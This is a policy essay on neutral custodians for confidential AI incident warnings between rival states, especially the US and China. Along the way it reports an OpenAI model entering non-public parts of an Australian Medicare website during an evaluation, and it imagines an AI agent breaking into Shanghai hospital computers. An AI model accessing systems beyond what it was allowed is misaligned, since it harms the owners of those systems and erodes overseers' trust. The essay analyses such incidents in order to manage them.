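Shumailov and colleagues conceded that engineers could only partly meet these conditions. Secure multiparty computation comes with mathematical proofs, but instructions in ordinary language are too imprecise for such proofs. In their test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged only 35% of solutions to a colouring puzzle correctly. That model is now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence of current models' abilities. Their proposal also needs someone to run the system, and they suggest a neutral party.

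Duddu and He built the first working version in 2026, using small open models on trusted hardware. Without further protection, queries designed to extract secrets succeeded about 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model to check and rewrite their answers. Average leakage fell to 5% or less in every test.

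That is a large improvement, but a rival can ask more than once. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of revealing a secret, the chance of at least one leak in twenty answers would be about 64%. The real leak rate could also be higher than Duddu and He measured, because they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter the answers and to check the filtered answers for indirect leaks. It may have missed the same hints both times.

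Their system also needed a list of the sensitive details in advance. For the file on the electricity model, A would list the port, the testing tool and the informant, but might forget the date of the failure, which could also give away the port. A more capable model might catch that omission, but only if it had information about what B could look up.

Restricting the output to "YES" or "NO" limits how much each answer leaks, but the leaks still add up. If B may choose its own questions, 22 are enough to single out one of the 3.65 million possible incidents, because each answer can halve the number that remain. The parties therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

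### How much is ready?

Researchers have studied many of these tools as ways to check whether states are obeying a future agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence. Three depend on security features in AI chips or on devices attached to them. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider the human sources the closest to ready, and expect that states could get round the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems.

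Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly found that most verification methods needed years of research, though inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology. They also doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attack by a well-funded state, and the attacks published the following year supported this doubt.

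Both reports concern agreements that a state might have strong reasons to break. A voluntary exchange of warnings is less demanding. Private set intersection and cryptographic commitments need no special hardware, so two rivals could start using them now for narrow questions. Trusted hardware is a sensible extra protection inside a neutral building. Using an AI model to decide what each rival may learn is still experimental.

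### Which tasks could the tools take over?

| Custodian's task | What the tools can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Encryption hides a message from the carrier, and a digital signature shows who sent it | Persuade both rivals to keep the channel open and answer |
| Holding | A commitment proves that a file has not changed | Decide whether the agreed reason for opening it has arisen |
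| Filtering | An AI model on trusted hardware can draft a version for each recipient | Work out what each recipient could infer from it |
| Checking | Trusted hardware can run an agreed test on a secret file | Find out whether the events in the file really happened |
| Publishing totals | Secure multiparty computation can add up reports that nobody else sees | Agree on what counts as an incident |

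Carrying is the easiest task to automate, although a diplomat can still help when one side stops answering. Holding is nearly as easy if A remains willing to open its own file. If B needs to open the file without A's help, A can encrypt it and divide the key among five neutral bodies, so that any three can open it together. Those bodies would have to decide whether a new blackout was similar enough to the first to justify opening the file.

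To compute a total, each state can split its count into random pieces that add up to that count and give one piece to each participant. Each participant then publishes the sum of the pieces it holds, and these sums add up to the total. Nobody sees another state's count, but this does not prevent differencing, where someone subtracts known figures from the published total to infer a hidden one.

Checking is harder to automate because the tools can test only what someone gives them. A program on trusted hardware could reproduce the fault in the electricity model without showing B the rest of A's file, but it could not confirm the blackout or the informant's accusation. Encryption would not expose a forged memo either.

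Any useful result from a cryptographic comparison also reveals something. If private set intersection shows that rivals A and B have both found the same flaw, B learns that A knows about it, which may be the fact A most wanted to hide. A has to decide before the comparison whether finding a match would be worth revealing this to B.

Rules agreed in advance can't cover every emergency. Suppose a hospital in a third state starts using the tampered model, but the program may send warnings only to A and B. A human custodian could call A that night and ask for permission to warn the hospital. The rivals could let an AI model make exceptions instead, but they would then have to trust its judgement much as they would a person's. The fixed limits that made it acceptable would no longer apply.

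## How do rivals share information about AI incidents today?

The United States and China agreed during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents directly, without a custodian. The White House published its summary of the visit on 25 September, and China published its own the next day.

Each government described the channel in a single sentence. The White House called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese wording is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced that both sides would use the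 new term "super intelligence".

The two governments also agreed to continue a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session due by November. Officials held the first session in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wu reported that the two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

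### What the governments have not settled

Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has publicly explained which incidents qualify for an alert, who will staff the channel or what the recipient should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into hospital computers in Shanghai on a Saturday night. An official in Washington has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report, perhaps before the company knows how far the agent got. The official also needs a Chinese counterpart who is awake and can understand a computer log. If officials in Beijing suspect an attack, they need to know how soon to expect an explanation. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common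 understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the channel before the September summit. On 10 November he said that a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not mentioned testing.

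Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

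Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November talks took place. The governments may count the leaders' meeting as those talks, but that hour also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran.

Conditions were not ideal for sharing confidential information about AI. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week. Bessent praised the military agreement, but in the same interview he complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An official who believes this will probably be somewhat suspicious of a Chinese alert about a runaway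 model.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China wanted to continue the bilateral talks with the United States but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### The case for a direct line

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a similar channel before the September agreement. They argue that existing hotlines are too slow for AI incidents and lack staff who can assess a technical report. The two governments also have no agreed definitions or procedures to fall back on.

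The proposed channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about incidents such as malfunctions, stolen models, criminal misuse and accidents that spread across borders. Governments would use other channels for hostile acts they blame on each other. Leaving out blame would make alerts easier to send, because the sender wouldn't have to reveal how it identified a culprit.

The State Department could run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI companies. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. The two sides would exchange routine messages between emergencies so the channel would work when needed.

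Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels, but they think this is less likely if both governments feel equally exposed. They also acknowledge that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for collecting AI incident reports, and a government can't warn its rival about an accident that no company has reported to it.

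Elmgren and Koh's evidence on hotlines is discouraging. Calls to the Beijing-Washington hotline, which connects the countries' political leaders, went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. China also left the defence telephone link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Elmgren and Koh recommend civilian agencies partly because military channels may be especially sensitive to politics, but calls to the leaders' hotline went unanswered too, so civilian control evidently does not guarantee an answer.

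*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a related IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, would make alerts part of a standing dialogue. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for alerts and review incidents together afterwards. Technical officials and industry representatives would take part. The dialogue is modeled on a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air.

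That agreement shows that the two countries can keep a narrow dialogue going for decades, with interruptions. It is a less reassuring model for a crisis. The Hainan collision happened three years after the two governments signed the agreement, and China cancelled its meetings, along with others, over Pelosi's visit. Regular meetings may well prevent some accidents, but they haven't made either side answer the phone after one.

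### Would a custodian have got an answer?

A neutral messenger would probably have made little difference in 1999 or 2001. Washington and Tehran need the Swiss because they have no embassies in each other's capitals, but the United States and China did. In 2001 the American ambassador in Beijing negotiated the release of the aircraft's crew. China could receive American messages and chose when to respond.

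A custodian might have a better chance than Washington of getting Beijing to accept a technical warning. Beijing can show anger by refusing a call from Washington, at little risk to itself. If it refused a neutral body's notice about a fault in China's own power stations, it would send a much weaker signal and could suffer a blackout. This is plausible but untested, and Russia's rejection of Switzerland as an intermediary in 2022 shows that an angry government may refuse a neutral body too.

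Nobody checks what either side reports through the direct channel, either. If Washington says that an escaped agent was an accident, Beijing has only Washington's word for it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation might begin with technical information that isn't sensitive, EconoTimes reported. That would be a sensible start, but the sensitive details are often what would make an alert believable. A custodian could examine them, though this would probably take longer than a phone call. The two governments could use the direct line for the first alert and ask a custodian to check it later.

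### What AI companies tell each other

Competing American AI companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six had signed an agreement on sharing information.

The forum described the arrangement at a workshop in May 2026, in slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members share three kinds of information:

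- vulnerabilities and weaknesses in their models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or an advanced cyberattack.

The forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, in which a company must notify a government body, and it advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger this duty. Engineers should be more willing to warn a competitor when the message has no legal consequences. But this also means a warning can reach five competitors without reaching the government or the people at risk. The slides do not specify who inside each company may read a warning, or whether a member may pass it to its own government.

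The six companies that signed in 2025 were all American, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not among them. A Chinese member would be awkward for the others, because it might have to report a shared software flaw to its government within two days. The forum therefore can't be a go-between for OpenAI and Alibaba, though it may be a useful one for OpenAI and Google. It also doesn't include organizations whose systems an AI model might damage, such as hospitals and foreign governments.

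### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported.

The Australian government heard about the incident only in September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

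Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI could have called any number of officials in Canberra, so the lack of a channel does not explain the delay. Either the company was slow to notice what its model had done, or it was slow to tell the victim. A custodian could not have helped OpenAI notice sooner. It might have helped the company disclose sooner if OpenAI had been more willing to confide in a neutral body than in the government whose website its model had entered. But the report would have incriminated OpenAI, and companies have little reason to file such reports unless someone requires them to.

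Even in September, Australia had no neutral source. Its officials could search their own server logs for the pages the model had opened, but they had to rely on OpenAI to learn what the model had been trying to do and whether the company still held copies of anything.

The breach would also have tested the American-Chinese channel if the website had been in Beijing. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A model looking at some health statistics wouldn't qualify. Yet Chinese investigators who found an American AI agent inside a government network would very likely have suspected espionage, and three months of silence would have strengthened their suspicion. A minor incident can be dangerous if it looks like an attack, so a threshold based only on harm would miss some of the cases where an explanation matters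 most.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 would not count as an incident under that definition either, because no AI system had failed or misbehaved. The companies' models had simply become good enough to find flaws in cryptography that people rely on. Different people learned very different amounts:

| Who | What they learned | When |
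|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses that each had found | Undisclosed |
| The US government | Enough to brief the British | Before the public announcement |
| Operators of the most sensitive US networks | That they should "immediately accelerate" the switch to newer standards | 2 December |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid | By early December |
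| Everyone else, including Beijing | That algorithms now in use have weaknesses, but the newer US standards do not share them | In pieces, until the companies' statement on 5 December |

The companies did not name any algorithms. Some of the most useful reassurance came from the *Financial Times*, which, according to Bloomingbit, reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. A bank could reasonably be unsure how far to rely on a newspaper report.

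Britain's confirmation came closest to an independent check. The Record reported that the British agency based its confirmation on an American briefing and saw no immediate threat. A bank in London has good reason to trust the confirmation, because British experts were risking their own reputation. Beijing has much less reason to, since Britain and the United States share intelligence closely and both might benefit from reading Chinese messages.

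China has particular reason to want a source it trusts. It has its own standard algorithms, and the companies' assurance covered only the newer American ones. A Chinese engineer could not tell whether China's algorithms had the same weakness, whether American intelligence was already exploiting it, or whether the companies had exaggerated. India and Brazil, which are not American adversaries, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

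A custodian with its own cryptographers could have checked the findings and vouched for them to every government, but it could not safely have told the governments much more. Software coordinators can give vendors the details of a flaw under embargo because the vendors need them to write a fix. Here, the name of an algorithm might be enough to help a hostile state with good mathematicians and its own AI models find the flaw. Most users needed to know only whether their system was affected and how soon to replace it, but even confirming that a system was affected would reveal part of the secret.

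The US government would also have been very reluctant to let the companies deposit such a finding with a neutral body. The National Security Agency had asked them to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a *New York Times* report. A method for breaking widely used encryption is valuable to any intelligence service, so the first government to learn of it has a strong reason to keep it from others.

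## What mandate, staff and trust would an AI intermediary need?

Intelligence services will often oppose giving a dangerous finding to a neutral body. A government might still allow it in some cases if it knew exactly who would read the finding. Several researchers have proposed international bodies for AI, but mostly to inspect data centres and AI models, not to carry confidential warnings.

### Who would read the files?

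In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that such a body would need access and credibility. It would need enough access to know where the largest data centres are, check that nobody smuggles out chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and test models against agreed safety standards. To be credible, it would need nearly everyone to trust it to understand the subject and care only about the facts. Brundage would seek that trust through strict procedures and a highly international staff.

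A custodian would need the same credibility, but depositors would also need to believe that it can keep a secret. Writing during the bombing of Iran, Brundage observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings there, and his point was that agreed facts don't prevent a war. An inspectorate can also measure uranium correctly and still lose the trust of the state that declared it, as Iran's accusations of spying show.

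In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses, without arguing for or against an AI agency. Krawec discusses three in detail. A public database of news and research seems the most feasible, because building it requires nobody's permission. Voluntary public reports by AI companies, including reports of incidents and misuse, come next. The least feasible is a confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware, which would need a central authority that doesn't yet exist.

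Krawec expects developers to submit chip inventories more willingly if they stay confidential. That reasoning applies even more strongly to incident reports. A list of chips might interest a competitor, but a candid account of an accident can embarrass the company and show others how to repeat it. If every report has to be public, companies will mostly report what they were already willing to announce.

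*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) has the clearest rule on who can read the information collected. It proposes a treaty to stop states from building AI capable of destroying humanity, under which a technical body would collect declarations about AI chips and large training runs. Several provisions promise secrecy. For example, inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and the body protects whistleblowers' identities. But under Article X, the body gives the United States and China everything it receives or produces and "does not filter or withhold information" from them, which, read literally, would mean giving the Chinese government the name of a Chinese whistleblower.

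This technical body is a shared inspectorate rather than a custodian, because it has no say in what its two most important recipients, the United States and China, learn. They also control the body, as the first members of a council that appoints and can recall its head and sets its budget, and each can veto its decisions.

Sharing everything with both countries suits the arrangement's purpose, because each would fear that the other was secretly building a dangerous AI, and a body that held anything back would increase the suspicion. But it would work badly for warnings. A Chinese company that told the body about a flaw in its own model would also be giving Washington the full details before anyone had fixed it.

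*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends something closer to a custodian, a centre where AI developers could share anonymised incident reports. Members would have different levels of access, and their fees might fund the centre. *FLARE-AI* (2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports of flaws with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaws. It also found that the field underuses existing coordinators such as CERT/CC. A centre for sharing incident reports could help OpenAI and Google, but it would need a different legal basis before the Chinese government would confide in it.

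### Five clauses

A custodian for rival states could start with a short agreement containing these clauses:

1. Scope: the body accepts confidential reports of AI incidents, near misses and dangerous discoveries that could affect more than one country. It does not cover weapons or military operations.
2. Depositor control: it passes on nothing without the depositor's consent, which may be limited to certain details and recipients.
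3. Imminent danger: it may send protective instructions without consent in a narrowly defined emergency.
4. Immunity: no member's courts or officials may search its files, question its staff or use its reports as evidence, including copies that others hold.
5. Separation from enforcement: it does not punish anyone, judge whether states obey treaties or give information to those who do.

The intermediary's mandate has to cover events that have not yet hurt anybody. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten cases. Under the criteria, five cases warranted international coordination, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The team also found that existing laws often apply only after harm has occurred. Under California's law on advanced AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident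 only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, by which time the thief may have had the model for months.

Gomez and colleagues would instead escalate three kinds of event immediately: an AI system helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its system. This list still leaves out a laboratory test in which a well-behaved model discovers a new way to attack other people's computers, so the scope clause mentions discoveries separately. A broad clause could overwhelm the staff with trivial reports, so the body should be free to decline minor cases, as CERT/CC is.

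Leaving out military systems is a loss, because a malfunctioning weapon is the accident most likely to look like an attack. Gomez and colleagues discarded three cases under their criteria, one of which concerned military targeting, which current rules exclude. But defence ministries would probably block an agreement that covered their weapons, and the rivals can use military crisis lines for weapons accidents.

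Letting depositors control disclosure encourages them to share more secrets but delays some warnings. Depositors could avoid much of this delay by specifying in advance, on the deposit form, which protective instructions the intermediary may send immediately and to whom.

In the remaining emergencies, a custodian could override a depositor's refusal under the conditions that Gomez and colleagues set for acting before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the source of the danger and the damage. They compare this approach with international health rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. The custodian should try to reach the depositor first, and it should send only the steps that people need to protect themselves.

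This exception will keep some depositors away, because a government can't know today how a duty officer will interpret "severe" in five years. But if the body let thousands of people die to keep a promise, it would probably not survive the discovery, and its other depositors would lose their protection too. A narrow exception seems worth the lost deposits if depositors can see every past use of it.

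Immunity from courts is easier to justify for a body that has no other protection. The treaty should state this immunity explicitly, because the interpreter's case at the Yugoslavia tribunal depended on what judges could infer. The main objection is that a company might deposit evidence to hide it from the people it harmed. The clause should therefore protect only the deposit. A court could still order the company to produce its own logs, and the company would still have to meet any legal duty to notify a regulator.

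Keeping the body apart from enforcement should encourage people to admit mistakes. Aviation investigators similarly study near misses without assigning blame, as Gomez and colleagues note. But staff may learn that a state is breaking an agreement and have to keep quiet, which will sometimes look like complicity and occasionally come close to it. If rivals also want to police each other's AI development, they should give that job to a second body with no access to the custodian's files.

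### Five thousand possible experts

To judge an AI incident, an intermediary needs staff who can read the model's logs, run the model again and work out whether the fault lies in its training, its instructions or the software around it. Depending on the case, it also needs experts in cryptography, power grids or dangerous pathogens. And it needs analysts who can predict what a rival would infer from each sentence of a warning. Intelligence services train people to do this but rarely lend them to other organizations.

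Engineers with the relevant skills are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies had roughly 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people were critical to building the most advanced models. They started from the contributors named in announcements and technical reports for six families of models, 2,164 at three American companies and 544 at three Chinese ones. These lists are crude evidence, because companies differ in whom they credit and the field has grown since. They still suggest that a rule barring citizens or employees of either rival would exclude many of the best candidates.

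But investigating an accident doesn't require the ability to build the most advanced model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain and Singapore have both produced software for testing AI systems that an international network of safety institutes has used. Third countries could probably supply most of a small permanent staff, though Beijing might object to British staff because Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States.

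Pay is a problem because AI companies can offer good engineers far more than international organisations normally do. Borrowing staff from companies or governments would save money but repeat UNSCOM's mistake. The body should employ its own staff, pay well above the usual international scale for the few jobs that require it, and keep outside specialists on retainer for rare subjects. New staff should sell any shares they own in AI companies, because the shares would give them a financial interest in how the body describes those companies' accidents. They should also stay out of cases involving recent employers and, after leaving, wait a year or two before returning to the industry.

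National security clearances would not work well for vetting the custodian's staff. They certify loyalty to one government, and Americans who hold them must report many of their foreign contacts to that government. The custodian would have to vet candidates itself before proposing them to the two rivals.

The body could also use AI models as investigators. Brundage hopes that capable and credible "AI auditors" will help with facts that are hard to verify, such as whether a company has quietly switched off a safety feature. But any model strong enough for this work probably comes from a company in one of the rival states, so the other state would suspect a hidden flaw. The body could run one model from each side on its own disconnected computers and have people examine the cases where the models disagree.

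### What the experts' questions give away

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety. The work may make AI more powerful in general, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information beyond the subject under discussion, or create an opening for sabotage.

Tests of dangerous abilities carry several of these risks. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers look for ways to get its best performance. One early technique was to tell a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. A rival that learns such a technique from an incident report can use it to improve its own models. Studying how AI might attack a country's infrastructure carries a different risk, because the researchers need to know a lot about that infrastructure.

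Bucknall and colleagues judge it safer for rivals to cooperate on common procedures and ways of verifying claims than on shared computers or tests. For a custodian, this suggests that American and Chinese engineers could write the reporting form and the definitions together. They could also build the software for submitting reports, if they published the code and paid outsiders to look for backdoors. Neither side's engineers should be present when the custodian's staff reproduce an incident.

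The body should also leave model weights with the companies that developed them. China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House. American companies are unlikely to be more willing to allow it. Staff could instead watch a company run an agreed test, though they would have to trust that it was running the right model.

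### Earning trust before a crisis

A state that pays a large share of the budget can threaten to stop paying. If the two rivals split the cost equally, either could close the body by withholding its half. It would be better to limit any one member's share, collect contributions several years ahead and hold a reserve, so that a dispute over one case doesn't immediately put salaries at risk.

The custodian should be based in a country that both rivals accept and whose intelligence service neither greatly fears. Wilkinson and colleagues argue, from cases in finance, cybersecurity and public health, that crisis responses work best when they use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems. Attaching the custodian to an existing organisation would give it buildings and legal immunity sooner. It would also expose the custodian to the disputes of that organisation's members, so the custodian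 should have its own files, staff and head.

No small organisation can be confident of keeping out a major power's hackers, so its best protection is to hold very little. The most dangerous details can stay on the depositor's premises, where the custodian's staff can read them. Scher and colleagues' draft has similar rules for training runs, under which reviewers may read sensitive code and data at the site, the system records what they open, and inspectors may not carry away storage devices. The custodian can keep its remaining files on computers with no outside connection and delete technical details once everyone has installed a fix.

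Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. A go-between needs the same habit, and enough minor business to practise on. *FLARE-AI* reports that researchers who find a flaw often have to fill in many overlapping forms to inform everyone concerned, so one form that reached both countries' developers would be useful even in a quiet year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether national reporting systems cover near misses and whether there are published records of how officials handled specific incidents. A custodian with two main depositors can't publish much about its cases without exposing one of them, but it can let both check its performance with drills.

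In one kind of drill, each rival deposits a file on a fictional incident and marks the details that must stay secret, such as which of twenty cities it happened in. The staff write a warning from the file, and the other rival's experts try to guess the city from the warning. By chance, they should be right about once in twenty drills. If they are right six times, the staff's warnings reveal too much.

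Another kind of drill looks for leaks. A state gives the body an otherwise ordinary file containing the password to a decoy computer, then waits to see whether anyone uses it. Suppose the state does this with thirty files, and every leak leads someone to try the password. If the body leaks one file in ten, there is only about a 4% chance that no password is used. If it leaks one in a hundred, the chance is 74%. A careful spy would read the file but not use the password, so the drill is good at exposing a careless organisation but poor at exposing a well-run penetration.

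### A lab finds a way to forge signatures

Suppose a company in state A is testing an unreleased model, and the model discovers how to forge a common type of digital signature. Power stations, including those in the rival state B, use such signatures to check that software updates come from the manufacturer. Anyone with the method could send them a malicious update.

If nobody used the signatures yet, the company could publish its findings. In July 2026, Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a common cipher, because neither affected systems in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Here, publication would help criminals attack before the power stations could change anything.

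The company will almost certainly go to A's government first. Anthropic and OpenAI did so with the weaknesses they announced in December, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", according to Anthropic. A's government may refuse to let the finding go further, but it has reason to agree, because B's own researchers may find the flaw soon and B may blame A for the blackout if criminals use the flaw first. This scenario assumes that it agrees.

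The company tells the custodian which type of signature is weak, what equipment uses it and what could replace it. It keeps the method. The staff can still check the claim:

1. They create a new pair of keys on a disconnected computer. The private key makes signatures and never leaves the machine. The public key lets anyone check them.
2. They send the company the public key and a random message.
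3. The company returns a forged signature for that message.
4. The staff check it with ordinary software. Without a working attack, the company would have practically no chance of passing.

B would find the test more convincing if B supplied the key. But B could then submit the public key of a manufacturer in A and get a forged signature for any update it chose. Before running the test, the body would have to make B prove that it held the matching private key.

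This check works only for an attack that someone can carry out. Many discoveries speed up an attack but leave it too slow to carry out. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that a computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but that an expert often has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement. In those cases, the staff would need to read at least a good part of the method.

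| Information | Custodian | State B | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which type of signature is weak | Yes | Only a list of several types to replace | General advice to upgrade |
| Evidence that the attack works | A forged signature | The custodian's word that it saw one | No |
| The method | No, it stays with the company | No | No |
| Which equipment to repair first | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company's name | Yes | No | No |

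Listing several types hides which one is weak, but it also leads to some unnecessary upgrades. If the list has five entries, B's mathematicians have five types to examine instead of one, which slows them down but doesn't stop them.

One agreed assessment could also prevent some confusion. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which outside cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later, the National Security Agency urged faster upgrades, while American agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat" in a separate statement. Caputo and colleagues reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. A custodian could have sent every government the same severity rating, though it couldn't have stopped the companies, agencies and newspapers from adding their own.

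The arrangement could fail at several points. A's intelligence service might use the flaw for a year before allowing the deposit, and the custodian would know only the date the file arrived. B might suspect that A wanted it to adopt a replacement that A had secretly broken, and no cryptographer can prove that a replacement will remain secure. The repair would also be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong and are hurrying, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. B's power stations would probably take longer, and B would know the whole time that somebody in A could attack them.

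### Delay, theft and hazards that fit in a sentence

The custodian's worst weakness is that it is slow. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds. A body that has to read a file, test the claim and obtain consent will act too late if an AI agent is already breaking into hospitals. The direct American-Chinese channel suits such emergencies better, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants either side to be able to use it for prompt warnings about its own models, EconoTimes reported. A custodian is more useful when a danger lasts for weeks or months, as a weakness in widely used cryptography does, or when one government doubts another's hurried explanation.

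The body would also give spies a single place to look. Leaving the methods with depositors reduces what spies could steal, but the remaining files would still show which systems were weak, and perhaps how slowly each country was repairing them. That could be enough to plan an attack. The body should therefore not keep a list of unrepaired equipment in B, even if this makes it harder to know whether its warning worked.

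The hardest objection is that a short description of some hazards gives away nearly the whole secret. The staff could test a draft warning by giving it to the best AI model they have, on a disconnected computer, and asking it to reconstruct the attack. If the model succeeds, the warning is too specific, but a failure doesn't show that the warning is safe, because the recipient may have a stronger model and will certainly have more time.

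Sometimes any wording specific enough to be useful will be too specific to be safe. The custodian might then ask the depositor to give the details only to a manufacturer that can include the repair in a routine update without explaining it. Where no such repair exists, as with a new and simple way to make a pathogen more dangerous, the custodian should refuse to take the description.
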